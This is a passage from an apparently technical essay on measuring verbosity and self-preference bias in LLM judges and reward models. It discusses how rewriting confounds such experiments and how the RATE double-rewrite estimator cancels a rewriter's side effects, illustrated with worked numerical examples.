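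An experimenter can tell the rewriter to preserve certainty. Belem and colleagues added instructions to their prompt to keep the meaning, not hallucinate and keep the degree of certainty. The share of paraphrases that altered the degree of certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over the models, and increases and decreases became about equally common. These errors would cancel in the average score only if judges rewarded a removed hedge as much as they punished an added one, and the peer-review results suggest that they don't. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a script to add hedges to the confident papers, all three reviewers they tested gave lower ratings. Removing words such as "clearly" from the confident papers made a significant difference to only one of the three. With judges like these, a rewriter that strengthens and weakens claims equally often could still lower the average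 score, and so make a verbosity bias look smaller than it is.

Belem and colleagues found more distortion at temperature 0, and most of the additional changes made the text more certain.

On average, Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the confident versions in the table 0.55 points below the originals but 0.22 points above the hesitant versions. Some change in the rewriting other than confidence must have lowered the scores by more than confidence raised them. It may have been the deletion of every reference to an appendix, which the rewriting prompt required. A researcher who compared only the originals with the confident rewrites would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 3.5 Flash penalizes confidence.

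### Resemblance to the judge's style

Many judges favor their own answers over those of other models, apparently in part because they recognize their own writing. Very small edits can weaken this self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a reason for each choice. Each model then judged its own answer against a rival's, in pairs where only one answer was correct. In cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, having another model replace two of its words with synonyms made judges recognize it less often and choose the rival's more often. The improvement was between 3 and 7 percentage points for four judges whose figures the paper lists separately.

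Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, although they had expected it to fall again because the judge could no longer tell the answers apart by style. Judges also became better at identifying their own answers. Mahbub and Feng's explanation, which they call shared belief, is that without a difference in style, the judge chooses the answer whose content it agrees with, which is its own.

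This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out a simpler one. The judge was paraphrasing an argument for a conclusion it had rejected, and it may have weakened the argument by dropping a detail or making a claim less certain. Mahbub and Feng had people check that the synonym edits did not lower an answer's quality, but they report no such check of the paraphrases. They also acknowledge not controlling for persuasiveness, tone or length. Unintended changes in the paraphrases could therefore partly explain the rise in self-preference.

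The two answers in a padding experiment are supposed to make the same claims, so agreement with those claims should favor neither answer, and style can influence the verdict more. If the judge also wrote the padding, it may choose the longer answer because its style is familiar, which would make the estimate of verbosity bias too high. The size of this effect is unknown, though GPT-4-Turbo showed no obvious sign of it when it judged its own padding in CALM.

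Using an unrelated model as the rewriter avoids the most direct form of the problem. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in a pair in either an attractive or a humorous style. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gave them. Among judges released in 2024, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points with the attractive style, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points with the humorous style.

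This result is compatible with Mahbub and Feng's because Chen and colleagues used open-ended instructions, where a judge is often uncertain which answer is right, and rewrote both answers instead of one. But self-preference may also have fallen because DeepSeek-V3 dropped some of the content that distinguished the two answers, which would have left the judge less basis for favoring its own.

To check whether rewriting changed the answers' meaning, Chen and colleagues computed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, for each original answer and each rewrite. They plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, and the two sets of points overlapped heavily. They concluded that the rewriting had little effect on meaning.

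The overlapping clouds in the plot show only that the rewrites, as a group, cover much the same topics as the originals. The plot would look the same if each rewrite were paired with the wrong original. It also covers answers from only one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Measuring the embedding similarity between each answer and its own rewrite would solve the shuffling problem but miss small changes that matter. In a preliminary test, Belem and colleagues had models make scientific findings more or less certain by changing a few words. The typical similarity between the original and altered sentences stayed close to 1, the maximum. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report a similarity of 0.998 between the original papers and the hesitant versions, which all six reviewers rated lower. Embedding similarity can help detect a rewrite that strays from the topic, but it barely changes when "may" becomes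 "is".

### Rewrites that fail outright

Some rewrites lose information because the model never finishes them. *The Test Oracle Problem* reports a convincing but false 32-point effect caused by such a failure. The experiment tested whether judges could tell a true answer from a false one that a language model had written. GLM-5.2 chose the true answer about 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish. The gap first appeared with 50 items and remained with 500.

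The researcher then had Gemini, instead of DeepSeek, write the false Turkish answers. GLM-5.2's accuracy was 61% on a set of DeepSeek's answers and 100% on Gemini's. But GLM-5.2's output was limited to five tokens when it judged DeepSeek's answers and not when it judged Gemini's, so the gap doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing.

The statistical checks did not reveal this, but reading the answers did. In 81% of them, DeepSeek had written only the start of a conversational opening, such as the Turkish for "of course". Another 12% repeated the true answer word for word, so the judge was choosing between identical texts. The rest were fragments. After the researcher raised the limit to 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to leave out conversational openings, 98.8% of its answers were usable, and GLM-5.2 chose the true answer in all 80 test items.

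A similar fault in a padding experiment would usually make verbosity bias look smaller. The judge may reject a padded answer because it stops in the middle of a sentence. If the rewrite merely repeats the original, the result is a tie. The error could also vary with the amount of padding, because longer rewrites are more likely to reach an output limit. An experimenter who tried several lengths might then conclude that judges dislike very long answers, when the judges were rejecting unfinished ones. Reasoning models can also use up the limit on hidden reasoning before they write any of the answer.

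### Checking what else has changed

Logging the length of every answer is the easiest safeguard. In the Turkish experiment, the faulty answers averaged 2.1 words and the corrected ones 20. *The Test Oracle Problem* recommends also reporting how many outputs are fragments or identical to their source, and fixing or excluding any condition in which such outputs reach 10%. Averages alone are not enough because they can hide individual failures, such as the expansions in Soumik's set that came out too short. A length log also doesn't reveal errors in content, such as a wrong date that leaves the length unchanged.

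When a script makes the change, another script can verify it. To demonstrate this, the same researcher wrote a program to change a number in each of 50 sentences and made it silently skip 20. Comparing each sentence with its original immediately identified all 20. A model's free rewrite can't be checked this way, because nobody knows in advance what the text should be. An experimenter can make part of the rewrite checkable by requiring the model to keep the original sentences word for word and only insert new ones. A script can then confirm that the original text is intact, and only the inserted sentences need closer inspection. This prevents the model from polishing the original sentences or changing their tone, but it makes the padding less natural.

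Entailment tests use a model to estimate whether one text supports what another states. Testing whether the original supports everything in the longer version checks for added information, and testing the reverse checks for lost information. Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran one such test, AlignScore, in both directions, but they report only the average. An average of 0.90 could mean added information, lost information or a little of both, and these shift a verbosity estimate in different directions.

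AlignScore detected changes in certainty that embeddings missed. The hesitant papers scored 0.895, against 0.965 for the confident ones, and their score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedging and emphatic expressions before the comparison. But a score for a whole document can hide a serious change in one sentence, especially if the rewriter left most sentences alone, as it did in these papers. An entailment test will also pass a corrected typo, a friendlier tone or a clearer restatement of a difficult point. Any of these can lead a judge to prefer the rewrite, legitimately or not, without adding a claim.

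A claim-by-claim comparison shows more precisely where a change occurred. Belem and colleagues used one for whole abstracts and radiology reports. A model looked for the counterpart of each original claim in the rewritten text and, if it found one, compared the certainty of the two. This procedure misses claims that appear only in the rewrite, so in a padding experiment the experimenter would have to repeat it starting from the longer answer. It also depends on a model to match the claims correctly. Belem and colleagues tested their medical version on 160 rewrites with known changes and found that it generally identified the direction of the change correctly, but they have not yet compared it with human judgments.

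Human readers can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. *The Test Oracle Problem* recommends reading 15 to 20 outputs for each combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any results. The number comes from a simple formula. If a share p of the outputs is faulty, the number a person must read to have a probability C of seeing at least one faulty output is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

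A person must read 13 outputs to have a 99% chance of seeing a faulty one if 30% are faulty, and 44 if 10% are. The recommendation therefore suits failures as common as the Turkish one. Someone who reads 20 outputs has only a 64% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 20. The recommendation also assumes that readers recognize faults, which is doubtful for changes in certainty, given how little Belem and colleagues' annotators agreed.

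Readers can judge whether a rewrite is better or worse overall by comparing it with the original without knowing which is which. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the synonym edits, with five people judging each pair, and found no difference in quality. With 2,500 judgments, even a modest overall preference would probably have shown up. This method is difficult to apply to padding because readers can see which answer is longer. They can say whether the longer answer contains anything new, but if they prefer it, that may be because they like longer answers.

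Repeating the experiment with a second rewriter tests whether the result depends on which model does the rewriting. If the estimate changes substantially, something other than length is affecting it, but the experimenter doesn't know what. In the Turkish experiment, switching from DeepSeek to Gemini revealed a large difference, and the researcher still drew the wrong conclusion from it. Agreement between two rewriters is reassuring only if they don't share the same fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite come from different companies, but both raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it, so an experimenter who used both could get the same inflated estimate of verbosity bias from each.

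## Rewriting twice to cancel the rewriter's own effect

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) allows for a rewriter's off-target changes by putting them on both sides of the comparison. Reber and colleagues presented the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The experimenter has a model rewrite an answer to change its length, then rewrite the result to change the length back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites without using the original answer's score.

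Suppose a short answer scores 5.0. Greater length is worth 0.2 points to the reward model, and any rewrite adds polish worth 0.6 points.

| Version | Length | Polished? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | short | no | 5.0 |
| First rewrite | long | yes | 5.8 |
| Second rewrite | short | yes | 5.6 |

A single-rewrite comparison subtracts the original's score from the first rewrite's and gives 0.8, four times the true effect. The double-rewrite comparison gives the correct effect, 5.8 − 5.6 = 0.2.

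The error changes sign if the experimenter starts with a long answer. A long, unpolished version of the same answer would score 5.2. Shortening it would give 5.6, because it loses 0.2 for length and gains 0.6 for polish. Lengthening it again would give 5.8. The single-rewrite comparison, long minus short, is 5.2 − 5.6 = −0.4, but the double-rewrite comparison is still 5.8 − 5.6 = 0.2.

### The estimators and their averages

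Let R(y) be the score of answer y, leaving out the prompt because it stays the same throughout. Re(y, 1) is the answer rewritten to be long, and Re(y, 0) is the answer rewritten to be short. The simplest estimator, which Reber and colleagues call naive, involves no rewriting:

average R(y) over the long originals − average R(y) over the short originals.

This estimator compares group averages, which confounds length with quality. The other two make a comparison for each answer and average the results.

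| Comparison | Short original | Long original |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) |
| Double rewrite | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) |

Each entry is the long version's score minus the short version's, so a positive number always means that length raised the score. Length doesn't divide naturally into two classes, so the experimenter has to choose a cutoff, such as a number of characters.

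Averaging the comparisons over the originally short answers estimates how lengthening such answers changes their scores. Averaging over the originally long answers estimates how much their length contributes to their scores. In medical trials, these are called the effects on the untreated and on the treated. The average over all answers weights each group by its size. If 700 short answers have an average effect of 0.4 and 300 long ones have an average effect of 0.1, the overall effect is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31.

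The three averages can differ substantially, and which one to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot could raise its scores by padding terse answers needs the average for short originals. A developer who plans to trim a wordy chatbot's answers needs the average for long originals.

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from an internet forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, and ArmoRM, an open-source reward model from 2024, scored all three versions. The last two columns are calculated from those scores using the formulas above.

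| Subject of the answer | Original length | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter games | short | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.147 | +0.038 | +0.007 |
| Solid-state drives | short | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| Aluminum foil | short | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.104 | +0.017 | −0.009 |
| Industrialization | short | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.121 | +0.022 | +0.007 |
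| Baseball and cricket | long | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.125 | +0.008 | −0.007 |
| Gravity | long | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.083 | +0.002 | +0.005 |
| A news website | long | 0.137 | 0.113 | 0.110 | +0.024 | −0.003 |
| Bombing a hurricane | long | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.140 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

With single rewrites, length seems to help all eight answers, by 0.019 on average. With double rewrites, length helps five and hurts three, and the average is 0.002. The naive estimate from the same answers is 0.014. Eight answers are far too few to establish how length affects ArmoRM's scores, but they show how much the estimated effect can depend on the choice of estimator.

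For a short original, the single-rewrite effect minus the double-rewrite effect equals the second rewrite's score minus the original's. Both texts are short, so this is the change in score from lengthening the answer and then shortening it again. All four short answers scored higher after the two rewrites, by 0.014 to 0.031. The originals were casual forum posts. One had a sentence that began with a lowercase letter and another had "ssd's" for "SSDs", and GPT-4o corrected both.

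### Why the errors cancel

The method assumes that GPT-4o's off-target changes come from the same distribution whether it is lengthening or shortening the text, and whether it is rewriting the text for the first or second time. The specific words it chooses may still differ each time.

The other assumption is that these changes have an additive effect on the score, so polish has to be worth the same in a long answer as in a short one. Reber and colleagues divide an answer's features into its length w, features z that no rewrite alters, such as its topic and language, and features ξ that a rewrite may alter, such as grammar and word choice. They assume that

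R = S(w, z) + P(ξ),

where S is the part of the score that depends on length and the fixed features, and P is the part that depends on everything the rewriter might disturb. Both parts may also depend on the prompt. The formula allows the value of length to vary with the topic, so a reward model could reward it in science answers and not in recipes.

Take a short original whose alterable features are v. The first rewrite is long and has new features ξ₁, and the second is short and has features ξ₂. The difference between their scores is

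[S(1, z) + P(ξ₁)] − [S(0, z) + P(ξ₂)] = S(1, z) − S(0, z) + P(ξ₁) − P(ξ₂).

Because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, P(ξ₁) and P(ξ₂) have the same average, so the last two terms cancel on average and leave S(1, z) − S(0, z). This is the treatment effect of length for that answer, since an ideal editor who changed only the length would leave P(v) in both versions, and it would cancel in the subtraction.

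The single-rewrite comparison leaves the term P(ξ₁) − P(v), the effect of replacing the original's grammar and wording with the rewriter's, and collecting more data does not remove it.

The rewriter's effect has to cancel only on average, not for each answer. The rewriter might add 0.9 points of polish on one pass and 0.3 on the next, which would put the comparison for that answer off by 0.6, but such errors average out over many answers. If the answers are sampled independently and the scores are bounded, the estimate's typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

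The rewriter can make unintended changes and still satisfy both assumptions. For example, it could always make answers more formal, or always remove their links, as long as it did so equally in both directions. The experimenter doesn't have to list these changes or know how much they affect the reward model's score. Methods that statistically adjust for confounding features do need such a list, and they give wrong results when it is incomplete.

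Some evidence suggests that rewriters are better at adding a property to an answer than at removing one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models rate the quality of rewrites from 1 to 10. With a simple instruction to rewrite the answer, GPT-5-mini's ratings averaged 9.38 for rewrites that added a property and 7.97 for rewrites that removed one. GPT-4.1-mini's averages were 9.44 and 8.43. A procedure that first collected evidence about what to edit nearly closed the gap, with GPT-5-mini's ratings averaging 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing. The ratings do not show which off-target changes lowered the scores, and a rewrite that merely failed to remove the property would also rate badly. Still, a gap of more than a point is a reason to check shortened and lengthened answers separately.

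A control rewrite can also give both texts the rewriter's polish. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a step in correcting reward models. It compares a wordier rewrite of an answer with a matched rewrite that is not meant to make it wordier, and trains a separate component to capture the changes that all rewrites share. In the polish example, the control rewrite of the short answer would score 5.6 and the wordier rewrite 5.8, so the difference would again be 0.2.

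In this design, both texts have passed through the rewriter once. RATE compares a text rewritten once with a text rewritten twice, which is a problem if the second pass adds further polish. But a control rewrite works only if the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes when told to keep the length as when told to increase it. Liu and colleagues use the comparison to decide how to adjust a reward model, so the accuracy of their corrected models is only indirect evidence that the comparison isolates wordiness.

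### Testing the correction

The round trip is a simple check on any rewriter. If its rewrites were perfect, a short answer that it lengthened and then shortened would score the same as the original on average. Reber and colleagues compared ArmoRM's scores for originals and second rewrites in two sets of answers. GPT-4o changed the length of ELI5 answers in one set and the sentiment of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preference data, in the other.

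The scores shifted in both sets. For the ELI5 answers, the two distributions still overlapped closely, but the single and double rewrites produced very different estimates of the effect of length for the short originals, the long ones and all answers combined. Because the effect of length is small, a shift that looks minor compared with the variation between answers can be large compared with that effect.

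The rewriter can also make a text worse. When GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, the final question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". The request was partly at fault, because a neutral question has no sentiment to reverse. Reber and colleagues therefore used only datasets in which the property was consistently well defined. Length meets this condition because every answer has a length.

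A shift after two rewrites shows that a single rewrite is unreliable, but not that the double rewrite is correct. Testing that requires a property whose true effect is known. Reber and colleagues created such a test with film reviews from IMDb. They chose whether a review began with a vowel, which should not affect its score, and added typos to the reviews that began with one. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change its first letter and also corrected the typos.

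In one example, the original review began with a vowel and scored −7.6. The first rewrite removed the initial vowel and scored −5.6, and the second restored it and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite comparison subtracts the first rewrite's score from the original's, giving −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the reward model appears to penalize initial vowels. But the first rewrite also removed the original's typos, and GPT-4o did not put them back when it restored the vowel. The double-rewrite comparison, which subtracts the first rewrite's score from the second's, therefore gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

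The paper prints ten sample reviews from this experiment with their ArmoRM scores, and three of them begin with a vowel. Those three show the same pattern, with an average score of 0.065 with the typos, 0.086 after one rewrite and 0.086 after two. But in two of them, the first rewrite still began with a vowel. For example, "Up until the last 20 minutes" became "Until the last 20 minutes". This does no harm when the true effect is zero. In a test of length, a rewriter that often left the length unchanged would make any real effect look smaller, though a word count would reveal the problem.

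The vowel test is the most direct evidence for the second rewrite because it isolates the error that the second rewrite is supposed to remove. It is also a favorable case, since GPT-4o corrects typos when rewriting in either direction and never reintroduces them, as the method assumes.

### Where a single rewrite does nearly as well

Another experiment tested whether RATE can separate the effect of length from that of a property correlated with it in the data. Reber and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify text as positive or negative, and treated its score for positive sentiment as the reward. Because the classifier is very accurate, they assumed that lengthening a review would barely change this score.

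They then built 11 collections of film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly related. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. Long and short reviews were equally common in every collection, as were positive and negative ones. The paper reports 9,374 reviews per collection, but the counts it lists after removing texts too long for the classifier add up to about 9,148.

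The naive estimate of the effect of length grew as the relation between length and sentiment became stronger. By the last collection, it was comparing long positive reviews with short negative ones, so it was measuring sentiment. The RATE estimate stayed close to zero in every collection.

The researchers repeated the experiment with helpfulness, a property that should raise the score. They used 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, which people had rated for helpfulness and complexity, and estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score while making helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate rose as this relation strengthened. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates both stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate was somewhat steadier.

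The single rewrite did nearly as well here because it removes the naive comparison's error, which was the main problem. It compares each answer with a version of itself, so it no longer matters that helpful answers in the collection tend to be complex. Constancy is also a weak test of the second rewrite, because an estimator that was always 0.6 too high would still be constant.

The equal group sizes may have helped as well. In the polish example, the single-rewrite comparison gave 0.8 for the short original and −0.4 for the long one, and the average of the two is 0.2, the correct value. In general, if polish adds the same amount p to every answer, the error in the overall single-rewrite estimate is

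p × (share of short originals − share of long originals).

The error is zero when the groups are the same size. An experimenter who can make only one rewrite per answer can therefore get some protection by using equal numbers of long and short originals, shortening the long ones, lengthening the short ones and averaging the results.

The protection fails when the two groups differ in how much polish they gain. In the vowel experiment, only the reviews that began with a vowel contained planted typos, so the other group had no matching error. In the ELI5 sample, the short answers gained 0.025 on average from the round trip and the long ones lost 0.009, and both changes pushed the single-rewrite estimate up. Balancing the groups would not have corrected this. The double rewrite can handle it because it requires only the rewrites to be alike, while the originals may differ in any way.

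### Length effects in three reward models

Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to three open-source reward models from 2024: FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, and ArmoRM. All three ranked near the top of the RewardBench benchmark at the time. FsfairX was widely used and had a reputation for favoring length. The company NCSOFT built OffsetBias to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including the preference for length.

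| Reward model, 2024 | Finding on length | Finding on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | the naive estimate overstates the effect | no fault noted |
| NCSOFT's OffsetBias | the remaining length bias is gone | the model penalizes complex answers |
| ArmoRM | little length bias | no penalty |

The FsfairX result suggests that the model's reputation for length bias came partly from the way people had measured it. A correction tuned to the naive estimate would therefore be too strong. NCSOFT's model lost its length bias, but the RATE estimates indicate that it also acquired an unintended penalty for complexity.

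The RATE estimates may also be smaller because the rewriter changed length too little. The naive method compares answers that people wrote at very different lengths, while the rewriter was instructed only to make an answer "longer" or "shorter", not by how much. If it changed the length less than answers naturally vary, a reward model with a steady preference for length would show a smaller effect under RATE even without confounding. Dividing each difference in score by the difference in word count would make the two methods' estimates more comparable.

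A complete ELI5 example in the paper, about why people shake their limbs after stretching, shows how much the lengths can vary. The original has about 70 words and scored 0.113. GPT-4o lengthened it to about 120 words, and the score rose to 0.127. GPT-4o then shortened that version to about 55 words, fewer than the original, and the score rose to 0.138. The effect of length is +0.013 with a single rewrite and −0.011 with a double rewrite.

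The original answer contained a placeholder where a link had been. GPT-4o kept the placeholder when lengthening the answer and dropped it when shortening the answer, so the negative result may have arisen partly because ArmoRM gave higher scores to tidier text, not just to shorter text. Over a large sample, such differences cancel only if GPT-4o tidies up as often when lengthening as when shortening.

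All of these experiments used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the rewriter. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. The method still requires human work, which Reber and colleagues describe as a cycle of generating rewrites, reading them and revising the instructions. For instance, when an answer was phrased as a question, GPT-4o tended to answer it instead of rewriting it, until they told it not to.

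GPT-4o also rewrote each answer without seeing the user's question. This keeps the procedure simple and probably matters little for length. But a rewriter told to write more cannot choose additions for their relevance to the question, so they may be less useful than what a chatbot would add when answering the question at greater length.

### Double rewrites with prompted judges

A prompted judge that chooses between two answers can replace the reward model. The experimenter shows the judge the first and second rewrites together and records which it chooses, instead of subtracting one score from another. Reber and colleagues give formulas for this case, but their experiments used models that score each text.

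*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied RATE to three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, then lengthened each answer and shortened the result. Three people compared each pair of rewrites without being told which was the lengthened one, and the majority's choice counted.

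On average, the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of the pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. These figures match the 89 pairs that had a clear human majority. With so few pairs, 60.1% is only just distinguishable from an even split if the four models tend to favor the same answers. The 26-point gap between models and people is much more certain. People usually did not prefer the longer version here, which also answers the objection that a preference for length is not always a fault because readers may share it.

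Bharadwaj and colleagues plot the results for the prompted judges but don't give a number for length in the text. They report that the judges differed from the human raters most on length and vagueness. Some of that disagreement must come from the raters, who were seldom unanimous. Their agreement score for length was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. This implies that only 14 of the 89 votes were unanimous. The raters clearly preferred the shorter versions overall, but their verdict on a particular pair is a poor standard for calling a judge wrong.

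The experiment lengthened every answer and then rewrote it back to its original length, so it estimates only the effect of lengthening answers that GPT-4o had written at its usual length. These answers were also already in GPT-4o's style, so the second rewrite had less polish to cancel than it did with forum posts and film reviews. The experiment is therefore not a strong test of whether the second rewrite is necessary for prompted judges.

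The lengthened answers may also have contained more information. In the paper's illustration of verbosity, a one-sentence answer about exercise gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, two examples of aerobic activity and a mention of the hormone cortisol. Rewriting twice does not correct for this, because shortening the answer tends to remove the added details.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on examples in which the rejected answer was a wordier rewrite. This reduced how often the models chose the longer version by 15.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 29.7). Only the rejected answer in each training example was a rewrite, so a model could have learned to penalize GPT-4o's style as well as the extra words. A penalty on style should not account for the reduction, however, because both answers in each test pair were GPT-4o rewrites.

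Not all researchers who work with prompted judges use the second rewrite. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, combine the scores of 11 or 20 small open-weight judges and try to reduce the influence of the judges' shared biases. They alter features such as verbosity and formatting, with a script or by having Llama-3.1-8B rewrite the text, and compare each judge's scores for the altered and original texts. Their method then gives less weight to the scoring patterns that shifted most.

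Polish added by the rewriter matters less here than in a measurement of verbosity bias, because the method does not have to determine whether length or polish caused a shift in scores. If several judges raise their scores because Llama-3.1-8B improved the grammar, the method discounts that increase, which probably reflects a bias worth discounting anyway. Lost or added information is more serious, because the method would then learn to discount judges for responding to a real change in quality.

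Shin and Sala's combined scores reduced the average error by up to 26.8% on tasks with numerical scores and raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points on tasks with two possible verdicts, compared with the best existing method on each dataset. An existing method remained slightly more accurate on one of the 12 datasets, a collection of online comments. These gains show that single rewrites can be good enough for correcting a panel of judges, but they do not measure how much any judge favors length. The second rewrite is meant to keep the rewriter's own effect out of that measurement.

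## When the rewriter's errors do not cancel

The double-rewrite comparison removes a rewriter's side effects only if lengthening and shortening produce the same ones. This is plausible for corrected typos but much less so for changes in information, because a rewriter has to cut something to shorten an answer and write something new to lengthen it.

### Information that disappears in one direction

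Suppose again that a short answer scores 5.0, that greater length adds 0.2 points, and that any rewrite adds polish worth 0.6. This time, shortening also removes a detail worth 0.3 points, and lengthening the answer afterwards doesn't restore the detail.

| Starting point | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5.0 | 5.8 (long) | 5.3 (short, detail lost) | 0.5 |
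| Long answer | 5.2 | 5.3 (short, detail lost) | 5.5 (long, detail still missing) | 0.2 |

The long original gives the correct effect of 0.2 because the first rewrite drops the detail. Neither compared text contains it, so the loss cancels. The short original keeps the detail until the second rewrite, so a long text with the detail is compared with a short text without it, and the value of the detail is counted as an effect of length. With equal numbers of short and long originals, the average effect is 0.35, and collecting more answers does not bring it closer to 0.2.

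Other imbalances leave other traces. The true effect of length is 0.2 in every row below.

| What the rewriter does besides its usual polishing | Estimate from short originals | Estimate from long originals |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| shortening removes a detail worth 0.3, and lengthening does not restore it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| lengthening adds a detail worth 0.3, and shortening keeps it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
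| lengthening adds a detail worth 0.3, and shortening removes it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the second pass adds a further 0.1 of polish | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A gap between the two estimates is a useful warning sign, and checking for one takes no extra work because RATE already computes both. In the eight ELI5 answers that Reber and colleagues print, the double-rewrite effect averages 0.004 for the short originals and 0.000 for the long ones. With four answers in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

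The two directions can agree even when the errors have not cancelled. In the fourth row, both estimates are 0.5 and both are wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues print an exercise example that could lead to this result, because its longer version adds several facts.

A gap also doesn't prove that something went wrong, because short and long originals are different answers and length may really matter more for one group. A third rewrite of the same answer would help separate the two explanations. Lengthening the version of the short original that scores 5.3 gives one that scores 5.5, so the measured effect is 0.2 between the second and third rewrites, compared with 0.5 between the first and second. Both figures come from one answer, so a difference between answers can't explain the gap between them. This is a proposed design, and it would require 50% more rewriting.

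Rewriters lose information on round trips. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields and then undo the edit in a separate session. A program written for each field compared the result with the original document. After one round trip, GPT-4o's documents scored 45.6% for similarity to the originals, GPT-5.4's 94.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.8%. GPT-4o was also the rewriter in the RATE experiments, but these tasks were far harder. The documents ran to thousands of words, and a typical edit split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. A round-trip score also doesn't show which step caused the damage, and the double-rewrite comparison is wrong only if the damage differs between the two rewrites.

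A short answer about solid-state drives in the ELI5 sample shows the opposite imbalance. The original lists "smaller form factors" as an advantage. After GPT-4o lengthened and then reshortened it, the answer also explained that these drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. If both rewrites contain such an addition, its effect cancels for this short original, as in the table's third row. A comparison using only one rewrite would have attributed that effect to length.

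A shortener that removed only the new padding would avoid the error in the worked example. It would turn the 5.8 version into a 5.6 version with the detail intact, giving an estimate of 0.2. An experimenter could try marking the added passages for the shortener or, if the lengthening only inserted sentences, delete them with a script. Laban and colleagues exclude such insertions from their benchmark because undoing them only takes cropping. Cropping would restore the original exactly, leaving a single rewrite instead of a double one. That is fine if the insertions left the original wording unchanged, because there is then no polish to cancel. The approach does not work for long originals, in which nobody has marked the padding.

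The published tests of RATE would probably not have revealed a loss of information. In the test with a sentiment classifier, the estimated effect of length stayed near zero, but a sentiment classifier is unlikely to lower its score when a review loses a plot detail. A better test would replace the reward model with a script or a person counting how many facts from a fixed list each answer contains. Padding by definition adds no facts, so the true effect of length on the count is zero, and any nonzero estimate would measure information gained or lost in rewriting.

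### When polish changes the value of length

RATE also assumes that length adds the same amount to the score of a polished answer as to that of an unpolished one. This assumption can fail for a judge scoring from 1 to 10 simply because scores cannot go above 10. In the following example, length again adds 0.2 to the score and polish adds 0.6.

| Short original | Ideal pair, unpolished | The two rewrites, polished | Double-rewrite effect |
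|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5.0 and 5.2 | 5.6 and 5.8 | 0.2 |
| 9.3 | 9.3 and 9.5 | 9.9 and 10.0 | 0.1 |
| 9.5 | 9.5 and 9.7 | 10.0 and 10.0 | 0 |

The scale's upper limit distorts many score comparisons, but here the distortion comes from the rewriting. Both unpolished versions of the 9.5 answer fit on the scale, so an ideal comparison would have found the full effect. Polish raises both rewrites to the top of the scale, where the judge can no longer score them differently. The estimate is therefore wrong even though the polish is the same on both sides, as RATE requires.

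This can happen even if the score has no limit. A judge might penalize repetition in a polished answer but not in a casual, badly spelled one. The double rewrite would then correctly measure the effect of length among polished answers, which differs from its effect among the answers people actually wrote.

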